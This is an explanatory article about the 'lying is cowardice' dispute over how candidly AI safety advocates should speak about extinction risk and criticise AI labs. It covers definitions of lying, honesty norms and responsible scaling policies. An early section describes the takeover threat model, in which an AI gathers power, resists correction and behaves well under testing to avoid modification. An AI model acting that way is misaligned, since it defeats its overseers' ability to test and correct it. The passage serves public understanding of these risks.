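# Candour and tact in AI safety advocacy: the "lying is cowardice" debate and public criticism of AI labs

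## The people, the organisations and the words in dispute

The "lying is cowardice" debate is an argument among people who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) about how openly they should speak about those dangers and the companies that create them. The name comes from "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", an October 2023 essay in which Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused much of their own community of hiding its wish for AI development to stop. Others replied that it is not dishonest to ask for measures a government might actually adopt. The argument has since spread to company safety policies, legislation, lobbying, protest and the moral standing of the people who build AI.

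Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. "Labs" are the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of its members work for the labs.

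### Why some researchers fear extinction

The most common account of an AI catastrophe begins with a lab that builds a system able to pursue goals on its own. Training is imprecise, so the system's goals differ somewhat from what its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A capable enough system would therefore tend to gather power and resist correction, and it might behave well under testing to avoid being modified. If people tried to stop a system much more capable than they are, they would fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing started much of the field, adds that engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one.

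Not everyone in the community accepts this account. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reported on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the takeover story to some degree and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some respondents worried more about political instability, extreme inequality or people gradually losing control of their own institutions. McLean chose the interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion and could not get anyone from Yudkowsky's institute, so the counts indicate the range of views but not how common each one is. When asked what the community had got wrong, respondents raised points from both sides of the later dispute. Some named its support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had fed a race. Others named its habit of putting people off with weird or extreme views, or the campaign for a pause.

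### A small world

Labs and their critics come largely from the same circle. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. It turned to the risks around 2005 and now argues for an international halt to the development of such systems. Many prominent researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI and its politics. In the early 2010s, people with similar worries took jobs at DeepMind and similar organisations, which could offer more money and research time than a university. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

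Much of the argument about candour took place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a movement interested in clearer reasoning, and many researchers publish their AI safety work there before (or instead of) sending it to a journal. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments, and the scores are public, so anyone can see when an accusation is unpopular.

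Funding is concentrated too. Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder with ties to effective altruism, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.

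Paul Christiano's career shows how close the ties can be. He worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. A project there became METR, a separate non-profit that tests the labs' models and has hired from both the labs and the funders. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reported that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at a lab.

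Someone who attacks a lab in public may be attacking a former colleague, a friend's employer or a possible future employer. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith, though the appearance of a conflict remains. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a researcher who rarely criticises Anthropic is protecting a career or knows the staff well and trusts them.

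The loudest critics have their own organisations. Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, a London AI company. Andrea Miotti, who has written with them about extinction risk, founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts bills, briefs lawmakers and produces publicity campaigns in Britain and the United States. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, in Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first demonstration that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its members want to pause development of the most advanced AI until it can be proved safe and is under democratic control.

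### Three public statements of 2023

Until 2023, most of this was a concern for specialists. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Within the next three months, the community had expressed its fears to the public in three quite different ways.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would oversee. The signatories described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" but said they did not want to pause AI development in general.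 The letter has 31,810 signatures, including Leahy's.

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. Days later, his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with a falling ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He was open about what enforcement might involve, writing that governments should track every advanced chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

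Reactions on the EA Forum to Yudkowsky's article anticipated the quarrel in October. One commenter expected the article to damage the community's credibility with people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another praised his honesty and consistency but called the plan insane, because it made sense only to someone nearly certain of doom. A third sent the article to four friends outside the field. One concluded that governments should slow AI drastically; another wanted safeguards but found the piece overwrought. Four friends are poor evidence of public opinion, but the second friend's answer is useful because it separates the warning from the way it was given.

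The last of the three was a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that hundreds of scientists and executives had agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble in which the organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. The statement proposed no policy, so a lab chief who planned to keep training new models and a campaigner for a moratorium could both sign it.

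### What "candour" can mean

The three statements differ in kind as well as strength. People who ask the AI safety community for candour may want its members to name their real concern, for instance by telling a minister that they fear human extinction and not only biased hiring software. They may want members to name who is at fault, by saying that a particular lab or executive is making the danger worse. Or they may want harsh language, which their opponents may dread.

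People can do any of these without the others. A scientist can politely tell a minister that she thinks AI may kill everyone and that she wants it stopped, without criticising any company. The signatories of the extinction statement named the danger without blaming anyone, while those who signed the pause letter blamed the labs in fairly measured terms. An activist can shout abuse at a lab's chief executive over copyright without mentioning extinction. Evidence that insults repel an audience is therefore weak evidence of how the same audience would take a calm warning, and a good reception for the warning would not justify the insults.

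By one insider's account, the AI safety community's own name is an example of softened language. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute believes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable, because it also covered problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. This partly worked, but the broader term also attracted researchers who did not work on extinction, and those who did then popularised "AI existential safety" to restore the distinction.

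### The Overton window and the inside game

Advocates of restraint often appeal to the Overton window, an idea from Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The center's president explains in its *Lehman Talks Overton* that politicians can support only policies that a large section of society already considers legitimate. Think tanks face no such limit, and the Mackinac Center sees its job as making impossible policies possible by informing and rallying the public. In the AI debate the phrase has come to mean, more loosely, the range of policies that anyone can propose in public without listeners dismissing the speaker as extreme.

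The idea of the Overton window supports opposite advice depending on the goal. An adviser who wants a modest bill passed this year has reason to stay inside the window, while a campaigner who wants a moratorium in five years has reason to ask for it now, because somebody has to argue for an unthinkable policy before it becomes thinkable. Center for AI Safety staff hoped for such a shift when they wrote, in the LessWrong announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they wanted to bring the risk "further into the overton window".

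Advocates face the same choice in tactics. People who play the inside game seek influence through access to companies and officials, and usually show restraint in public to keep that access. The outside game applies pressure through public criticism, campaigns, mass lobbying or protest. (Some forum writers count only the labs as "inside", so for them a quiet meeting with a minister is part of the outside game.) Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists two points in the inside game's favour: President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which included transparency rules, and the British institute, which recruited from the labs to test their models. But the record is mixed, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

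Outsiders see little of this work. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, spends 70 per cent of its effort on private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker, according to *The Invisible Side of AI Governance*, a post by one of its staff. The staff member thinks the community neglects such work because nobody writes about it. That may be right, but outsiders mostly have to rely on insiders' accounts of what the memos achieve and even of what they say, which raises the question of honesty in the inside game.

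### Four things an adviser might do

A policy adviser who privately wants a moratorium (a binding halt to developing more capable AI) might meet a minister to discuss a bill that would require labs to test their models for dangerous abilities.

She might state a falsehood. The minister asks whether she thinks development should stop, and she says no.

She might mislead him with true statements, answering the same question by saying that testing has already caught serious faults and that several labs could live with the bill. She picks these facts so that he will think she is content for development to continue. A rule against saying false things would not forbid this. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a LessWrong post on honesty, points out that everyone selects which truths to tell, if only to look good, so a person can go a long way towards deceiving others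 without saying anything untrue.

She might keep silent about a moratorium and tell the minister only what the tests would cost, which is all he asks. Her silence misleads him if he assumes that any safety expert who wanted a halt would say so, but not if he sees her as a technician there to provide a costing.

Or she might practise second-best advocacy, arguing for the testing bill because she thinks parliament would reject a moratorium. She can do this openly, telling the minister that she would prefer a halt, that she does not expect one, and that the bill is worth passing anyway. A commenter on the essay by Leahy and Gabe compared this to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour while wanting $20, which the commenter considered dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends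 a version of this approach, in which advocates take what progress they can get today and draft stronger rules for a time when governments want them.

A real career is likely to mix these. The adviser might begin by stating her preference openly, drop it from her speeches after a few months because it distracts from the bill, and then give a journalist an accurate but evasive answer when he asks about it. Leahy and Alfour would call that lying, while several of their readers would use the word only for the flat "no".

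## The 2023 essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" and what counts as a lie

Leahy and Alfour, who signed as "Gabe", published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on 24 October 2023, on Alfour's blog and on the forums that many of the people they accused read every day. The essay begins with their conversations about pauses and moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors, business contacts and politicians. Leahy and Alfour thought too many of these people reasoned in the same four steps. First, stopping AGI progress would be great but is not feasible. Second, they should argue for a policy that is feasible. Third, officials would take them less seriously on that policy if they voiced an extreme belief. Fourth, they should be tactical in what they say, while avoiding outright lies.

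An adviser who reasons like this has taken care never to state a falsehood, and she would probably be surprised to be called a liar. Leahy and Alfour call such people liars, and much of the dispute since has been about whether that was justified.

### The argument, premise by premise

The essay is a rebuke and not a proof, but six premises carry most of the argument:

1. Many people in the AI safety community privately believe that AGI progress should already have stopped, and that otherwise there is more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. In public they have kept quiet about this and spoken up for milder views.
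2. Anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever the intention and however it feels.
3. People hide these beliefs to gain influence, so they are lying for personal gain.
4. Lying to the public about grave matters is wrong, even for someone who expects honesty to increase the danger.
5. Silence makes it more costly for other people to speak.
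6. If respected people in the community said what they believed, others would join them, and together they would delay AGI for longer than any company's safety policy could.

The essay's ban on lying about grave matters is a moral claim. Its definition of lying is also a moral claim in practice, since most people hear the word as a condemnation. Leahy and Alfour also made factual claims about what the community privately believes and why its members keep quiet, which they based on private conversations that readers could not check. Their claims about the effects of silence and honesty are mostly predictions.

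The essay's moral claim depends on its predictions more than it first appears to. Leahy and Alfour asked whether a person should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chance of doom, and answered with a capitalised yes. They presented this as a choice between deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. But most of their reasons concern results. They argued that a lie harms potential allies the liar doesn't know about and makes people nearby more willing to lie, and that junior staff copy their leaders. They also argued that honest speakers can now find allies because extinction risk has gone mainstream. Honesty and good results rarely conflict if all this is right, but a consequentialist has little reason to accept Leahy and Alfour's answer if the claims are wrong.

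Leahy and Alfour drew on their own campaigning to argue that silence does harm. People had often told them that they were in the minority and that most of the community saw an acceptable way to continue AI development. Their most recent example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Community members had endorsed RSPs far more loudly than any private wish for a halt, and the companies used this against the campaigners. Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, who replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views.

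In Leahy and Alfour's forecast of what honesty would bring, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy first issue a press release saying that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that there is more than a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying if it does not. Safety staff at the labs and any lab leaders who agree repeat the message. These people then organise openly against companies that race, and settle on a plan with the stated goal of a world where humanity's existence is not at risk. Leahy and Alfour admitted that honest people would "suffer a personal hit in the short term". They did not estimate how likely each step was to lead to the next.

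Even the press release requires signatories who believe it. One commenter put the chance of doom at roughly 35 per cent but thought that a regulator enforcing good safety standards could bring it below 5 per cent. Someone with those views would be badly frightened but still could not honestly sign. Another commenter asked what "in a sane world" meant, since many opponents of a pause object because of facts about this world, such as the existence of competitors like Meta.

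A later EA Forum post, *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, sets morality aside and argues that even someone with no scruples about shading the truth should avoid it if they cannot reliably predict how public debate will react. This weakens the case for the tactical insiders' plan, which depends on moderation today leading to influence later. It weakens Leahy and Alfour's timeline nearly as much, because that is also a forecast of how public debate will react.

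### How LessWrong readers took it

By 2026, LessWrong's *Honesty*, the site's index of posts on the subject, listed the essay with 14 points and 74 comments. An earlier version of the listing shows 31 points and 73 comments, so the score fell by more than half while the essay gained only one comment. The index gives 135 points to a 2019 post by Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, about how people deceive each other without lying. Readers were evidently willing to hear that true statements can mislead, so perhaps the essay's accusation or its tone put them off, though voters don't give their reasons.

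Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked with Christiano, objected to the accusation itself because he thought nobody should accuse another person of bad faith without really strong evidence. Once you treat someone's words as calculated moves, you can no longer take them at face value, and the two of you cannot look for the truth together. But evidence of a hidden belief is hard to find, so a strict version of this norm would protect anyone who hides beliefs well.

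Another commenter denied that the community had made the campaigners' work harder, noting that the heads of leading labs had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction and that the campaigners regularly cited them. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, the commenter argued, their chiefs might have dismissed the subject as science fiction. Someone replied that impressive systems made important people worry, so without OpenAI advancing the technology, distinguished scientists would have raised the alarm at the same level of capability, and the public could have sided with them. Neither commenter had a way to test these claims about what would have happened.

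The phrase "lying for personal gain" started a long argument. One reader, who accepted most of the essay, thought the phrase silly when applied to someone who misleads officials in the hope of a wonderful future for everyone. Alfour replied that some actions help everyone, such as raising standards of argument, while others help the person who takes them, such as making money. He said self-serving actions were for personal gain, whatever the person's final goal. The reader then imagined that the first step on the most likely path to saving the world happened to earn him a million dollars. The money, he argued, would not be evidence of why he took the step. He added that the phrase predictably misleads people about the accused person's motives and so fails the essay's own test. A third commenter made the more modest suggestion that people about to do something wrong that also benefits them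 should demand more confidence than usual that it is justified.

One reader also objected to the title, pointing out that the authors accuse people of seeking power but never argue that anyone is a coward.

Soon after publication, habryka and Alfour discussed the essay's tone in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts under that name, thought the essay "sure isn't the best way to express this". But he had long had similar feelings, saw hardly anyone else voicing them, and preferred a clumsy statement to none. Alfour did not defend the writing, and said he had expected the site to find it too aggressive. He complained that many effective altruists and rationalists want qualifiers on claims he is quite confident about. Yet about a year earlier, he had asked habryka to delete comments under an OpenAI employee's post, one of which compared the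 company to the tobacco firm Philip Morris. Alfour had taken the comments as insults, while habryka considered the comparison fair criticism.

### The $20 minimum wage

On the EA Forum, the most upvoted reply to Leahy and Gabe came from a commenter named Daniel. He accused them of winning by definition, by stretching the loaded word "lying" to cover their opponents, who were then left to defend it. He thought most people would at most call such behaviour lying by omission, which they don't consider as bad as stating a falsehood. He would have liked the essay much better if it had said "mislead" or "act coyly about true beliefs" instead of "lie".

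He also thought that "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" treated advocating a second-best policy as dishonest in itself. His counterexample was a campaigner who asks for a $15 minimum wage while wanting $20. She deceives nobody if she admits this when asked, but she states a falsehood if she tells an interviewer that $15 is the highest wage she would support. People can disagree about whether she is dishonest about what she wants if she never mentions $20 and answers every question about it by listing the benefits of $15.

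The comparison also makes AI policy advocates look slightly better than they should. Voters expect a wage campaigner to want more than she asks for, and few would take a $15 campaign as evidence that $20 is extreme. To match the situation Leahy and Alfour described, opponents of a $20 wage would have to cite the $15 campaign as proof that even the unions find $20 unreasonable, and the campaigner, who wants $20, would have to say nothing. Her message would be the same, but she would know that people were drawing a false conclusion from it, and she could correct them in a sentence.

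A commenter, Alex, found Daniel's complaint pedantic and asked why he didn't engage with the essay's point, which he had obviously understood. Alex had seen readers respond to other unpopular ideas on the forum, such as post-growth economics, by attacking the style or a side issue and ignoring the main claim. He thought it telling that by far the most upvoted comment on an essay with such serious implications was about its wording. Daniel replied that he had nothing useful to add on the substance and would not have commented if the rhetoric had been fair. A third commenter, Nick, shared Alex's general worry but thought rhetorical tricks made up a large part of this essay's argument.

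Nick seems right about the definition. When an argument goes from "hides beliefs" to "lies" to "acts wrongly", an objection to the middle step is an objection to the substance. But Alex has a point about everything else. Daniel's comment does not settle whether many people were hiding a wish for a halt, or whether their silence hurt those who spoke.

### Alfour's follow-up

Alfour answered his critics in a second post, where he broadened his definition of a lie. He wrote that a lie is any communication of "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omission, misdirection and ambiguity. People can even lie by accident, just as they can insult someone by accident. But he held that lying is sometimes right, for instance to a murderer who asks where your friend is, and sometimes harmless, as in a bluffing game.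 He also thought the public had no right to know whether a famous person is gay.

When Alfour calls someone a liar, he means that they follow a predictable pattern, and he is forecasting that, for now, anyone who listens to them on a certain subject will end up with less accurate beliefs. He once worked with someone who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and promised each time that the next was certain. Alfour counts the fifth promise as a lie because a moment's reflection would have prevented it, though he admits that most people would call it "bullshit".

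He also thinks honest people can lie consistently if they belong to a dishonest group. Newcomers to a group raise objections. Most are misunderstandings, but a few are reasonable and hard to act on, so members come up with replies that are good enough for a newcomer. Over time they remember the replies that worked best. The next honest recruit hears a polished answer to every doubt, finds it convincing, and repeats it in public, believing she worked it out herself.

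This is a believable account of how a lab employee might come to defend the lab. It applies just as well to a campaign for a moratorium, and Alfour accepts that the problem affects groups of every kind. But the account does not justify the word "lie". An outsider has to decide that the recruit's sincere argument is wrong before he can call it a lie, and calling it a lie then adds only blame to that judgment.

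Alfour advised making sure that lying has consequences. He would challenge people who mislead others, preferably in public, but would not insult or expel them. He warned that private debate lets an opponent practise without risk, and he had seen people concede a point in private and then ignore it in public, once the next day. He recommended asking simpler and more concrete questions until the other person commits to an answer, and getting that answer in writing. Most of this is good advice however one defines lying, since a written answer to a plain question is useful whether the other person is deceitful, tactful or confused. Penalising people for accidental lies is harder to defend.

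Several readers of the two posts objected that nobody can avoid omissions. One takes a weekly iron supplement and never mentions it, so acquaintances presumably believe he does not. He suggested qualifying the definition with the ideas of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how listeners draw conclusions from what a cooperative speaker would normally mention. No one expects to hear about supplements, so leaving them out misleads nobody in a way that matters. Another reader asked Alfour for his five most controversial political opinions, since by his own rule he should not omit them. A third knew things under confidentiality agreements that affected his other beliefs, and wondered whether he could give any honest answer when asked about those beliefs.

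The sharpest question about the word "predictably" was who has to be able to predict the false belief. If the speaker has to foresee it, nobody can lie by accident. A listener who foresaw it would discount the statement and come to no harm. An all-knowing observer could foresee it, but nobody can consult one. The same commenter suggested a jury of the speaker's peers, who would ask what someone in that position should have known. That is workable and resembles how courts judge negligence, but it makes whether someone lied a matter of opinion in the cases where people disagree.

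### Older rules about lying

Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted one requires a statement that the speaker does not believe and wants someone else to believe. The statement need not be false, so a minister who tells a reporter that a bill will pass, while privately expecting it to fail, has lied even if it passes. Under this definition, a statement the speaker believes is not a lie, even if it leaves something out.

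Yudkowsky long followed a rule of never saying anything literally false. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he calls it the wizard's code, after the wizards in an Ursula Le Guin novel, who may withhold the truth but never say anything untrue. He believes the rule makes a person easier to trust and helps her think clearly. But it is hard on people who cannot quickly find a true reply to "How are you?", and he would break it himself to hide fugitives from the Nazis. He therefore proposed a different standard, meta-honesty, under which a person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely honest when someone asks in what circumstances she would lie.

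A minister could use this by asking an adviser whether she would ever praise a modest bill while hiding a wish for a halt. If she says yes, he knows that her praise for such a bill doesn't rule out her wanting a halt. She could instead refuse to discuss a moratorium at all, but Yudkowsky points out that a refusal protects a secret only if the person refuses every time, including when she has nothing to hide. If the adviser declined to comment only when she wanted a halt, her refusal would reveal that she wanted one.

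Yudkowsky also doubted whether listeners appreciate silence as much as speakers do. He cited seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, on deception meant to help the person deceived. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. These results should worry anyone who expects an audience to forgive an omission because no sentence was false, though the experiments were not about policy advice.

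Davis thought that the wizard's code might train people to deceive. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, he took an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government laboratory wants to discredit an excellent new metal. Its report warns that after heavy use a fissure "may appear" and that an unknown molecular reaction "cannot be entirely discounted". Davis imagined a young scientist writing this, stopping after each sentence to ask whether it is literally true, and finding every time that it is. If someone has a reason to deceive and you forbid one method, she will tend to use the nearest one you have not forbidden. Davis also distinguished a sentence that is true as the audience will understand it from one that merely has some true reading. He admitted that he had no better theory of honesty.

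The blogger Scott Alexander worried about the opposite error, and in "Against Lie Inflation" he argued for reserving "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. He thought that if reasoning badly because you want a certain conclusion counted as lying, almost everyone would be a liar and the word would convey nothing. He also argued that people listen when told they may be biased but get angry when called liars. Davis replied that anger is no evidence about whether a person is deceiving anyone, and that a narrow definition lets the guilty pass off lies as smaller faults. Alexander answered that people invent definitions in order to communicate, so the effects of using a definition are a good reason to choose it over another.

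Alexander's argument works better against Alfour's follow-up than against the original essay. It applies to the sincere recruit who repeats her group's arguments, but the person who follows the four-step reasoning in the 2023 essay knows what she believes and chooses to hide it, so nobody could excuse her as merely biased.

In May 2024, three anonymous forum writers proposed another distinction, between "shallow honesty" and "deep honesty". Shallow honesty means avoiding false statements but choosing true ones for their effect, for example by searching for whatever message makes an audience most worried about AI. Deep honesty means explaining what you actually believe and letting listeners respond as they see fit. The writers' case for deep honesty is partly practical. If an advocate compares ten ways of presenting a policy and picks the one she expects to work best, she has probably overrated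 it, because her estimates contain errors. If she explains her real view instead, the listener may be able to tell her something she doesn't know. The writers do not recommend deep honesty with hostile audiences, and they allow a speaker to avoid a topic if she says that she is avoiding it. One of them was questioned for about half an hour at a border after being candid on the way to a conference about AI risk.

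### One sentence, tried against each rule

Suppose an adviser who wants a moratorium tells a minister that a testing bill "is a good step". If she privately thinks the bill is useless, her remark is a lie by any of these definitions. If she means it, whether it counts as a lie depends on the definition and on whether the minister has asked what she really wants.

| Standard | He has not asked about a halt | He asks if she wants a halt, and she says only this |
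|---|---|---|
| Most widely accepted philosophical definition | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Yudkowsky's wizard's code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yudkowsky's meta-honesty | Allowed, if she would admit to the practice when asked | Allowed only if an unusually honest person would also evade |
| Alexander's narrow definition | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Davis's objection to the wizard's code | Deceptive if she chose the words to mislead | Deceptive |
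| Deep honesty | Falls short, unless she says that she is leaving something out | Fails |
| Alfour's anti-information | A lie, if he will predictably think she accepts further development | A lie |

Some of these rules apply to what the speaker says and others to what the minister ends up believing. Calling testing "a good step" is true if it means better than nothing. But the minister may take it to mean that testing is a step towards making continued development acceptable, which the speaker does not believe. A rule that applies only to her words allows this, even when he has asked her directly.

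In a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, LessWrong commenter Eli Tyre described policy advocates who promote AI rules by talking about engineered bioweapons while worrying more about AI taking over. He did not consider this a lie, because they do fear bioweapons and nobody in politics says everything. But he would call it lying if an advocate, asked directly about a takeover, gave an answer that implied a lower risk than they privately believed in.

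Another commenter tested this against a real case. At a US Senate committee hearing, Senator Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, a prominent figure in AI policy, said "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and listed measures that would help whether AGI was near or far. The commenter believed that Matheny was more worried than his answer suggested. A second commenter watched the recording and thought he was expressing uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, which was part of the question. A third pointed out that the other two witnesses had both addressed apocalyptic risk, and concluded that Matheny had avoided the subject, which was hiding but not lying. All three were guessing at what he privately believed, and neither Tyre's test nor Alfour's can settle the case without knowing that.

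### Replacing "lie" with "mislead"

If Leahy and Alfour had taken Daniel's advice and written "mislead" throughout, their definition would have been hard to dispute, because hiding a belief in a way that predictably gives people false ideas does mislead them. But it would no longer have followed automatically that the silence was wrong. Everyone misleads someone about minor matters such as iron supplements, so they would have had to explain why this silence is worse. They could have argued that the subject is everyone's survival and that the silent people are the experts whom officials consult. The duty to speak is strongest when an official asks an expert directly, or when the expert learns that others are citing her as an opponent of a halt.

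Many of the critics accept the moral claim in this form. The commenter with the 35 per cent estimate, who had called the essay misleading and needlessly adversarial, nonetheless found it "sketchy" to withhold true statements to stay respectable and gain power. Another thought that organisations should publish both what they ideally want and what they are currently pushing for. A third wrote that he would gladly press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, although he did not think it very important for everyone to say so. One commenter who disagreed wanted scientists to declare that AI could be catastrophic but saw no reason for them to call for a pause, because he doubted that a generic pause was good policy. The argument does not apply to him, because he is not hiding a wish for a halt.

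If the conduct is not called lying, the accusation of personal gain no longer holds, because it is a claim about motive and "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" offers little evidence for it. There is still reason for suspicion when silence also helps a career. The forecast that honesty would win more time remains as uncertain as before.

The claim that silence burdens other people does not depend on calling silence a lie, and Tyre had some evidence for it. While evaluating a grant, he talked to a number of people in AI policy with ties to effective altruism, and almost all of them worried that newcomers would "poison the well". An amateur would present a policy badly, congressional staff would dismiss it, and a more skilled group that brought a similar policy six months later would have to overcome the bad impression. Tyre thought this effect was real. He also guessed that fear of it pushes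 people in the field to keep their stranger beliefs to themselves, and that by staying inside the Overton window, they collectively help keep it from moving. He stressed that he was far removed from policy work, and one of the people he spoke to wanted new groups to argue for different policies in their own way.

The adviser could meet every standard in the table by practising second-best advocacy openly. It is unclear what she would lose by doing so. Tyre had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost credibility by admitting to serious concern about an AI takeover. He suspected that the same admission would sound much less strange coming from fifty people at well-known institutions than from Yudkowsky alone.

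## Whether supporters of responsible scaling policies hid their views

Leahy and Alfour called responsible scaling policies the "newest example" of the lying they had encountered, and called Paul Christiano's silence the "loudest". They said that anyone who believed all AGI progress should stop in a saner world could prove them wrong by writing so publicly. Three prominent supporters of the policies wrote about pauses that same month, so readers can compare their published views with those Leahy and Alfour accused supporters of hiding.

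### How an RSP works

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, published a general definition in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In an RSP, a company states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or to keep "scaling" (training more powerful ones).

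The company names a dangerous capability, such as knowledge of biology that would help someone make a weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models for signs that they are approaching the threshold. A model that crosses the threshold requires stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse or theft. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops until they are.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic (2026) later said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original promise that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its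 safety procedures.

### What three supporters wrote

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, posted *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) on 14 October, ten days before the accusation. He was glad that campaigners were building public support for a pause but thought they were not asking for anything definite. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He said he empathised with people who wanted a full stop but did not think it was "(yet) realistic". He thought even a full stop would be easier to reach through RSPs, by setting thresholds that no company could meet.

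Hubinger also described how he hoped the policies would work. Labs would promise to stop scaling if their models reached certain capabilities, and governments would then turn those promises into law. While models were not too powerful, tests could show that a model was unable to seize power even if it tried. Later models might be able to, so labs would have to show that they would not try. Nobody knew how to test for that reliably, so labs would have to understand the inner workings of their models well enough to prove them safe, or stop scaling until they did.

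He reasoned from what was feasible, much like the people Leahy and Alfour described. But he did so openly, and nothing in his post suggests that he privately wanted a stop.

Christiano's post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), appeared within days of the essay and had reader comments by 31 October. He wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until developers were better prepared. In his opening summary, he said that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included computer hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs, and he gave pauses their own section. The sentence about pausing immediately is less prominent, appearing in the middle of his case for RSPs. In the next sentence, he called it defensible for companies to continue if they have a good enough plan for noticing and responding to rising risk.

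Christiano therefore did not quite match the person Leahy and Alfour had in mind, someone who thinks development should already have stopped but says something milder. He thought a worldwide pause would be safer but would have major downsides and was unlikely to happen soon. He was unsure whether pausing large training runs only in the West would help. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so development could catch up very quickly afterwards, and some of it might move to countries with laxer rules. One commenter objected that this argument lacked historical support and weakened efforts to restrict AI companies.

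Christiano estimated that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A reader of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* found this claim "wild". Christiano admitted that even with such a policy, private companies might be imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible". He did not think voluntary action was enough, and believed a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

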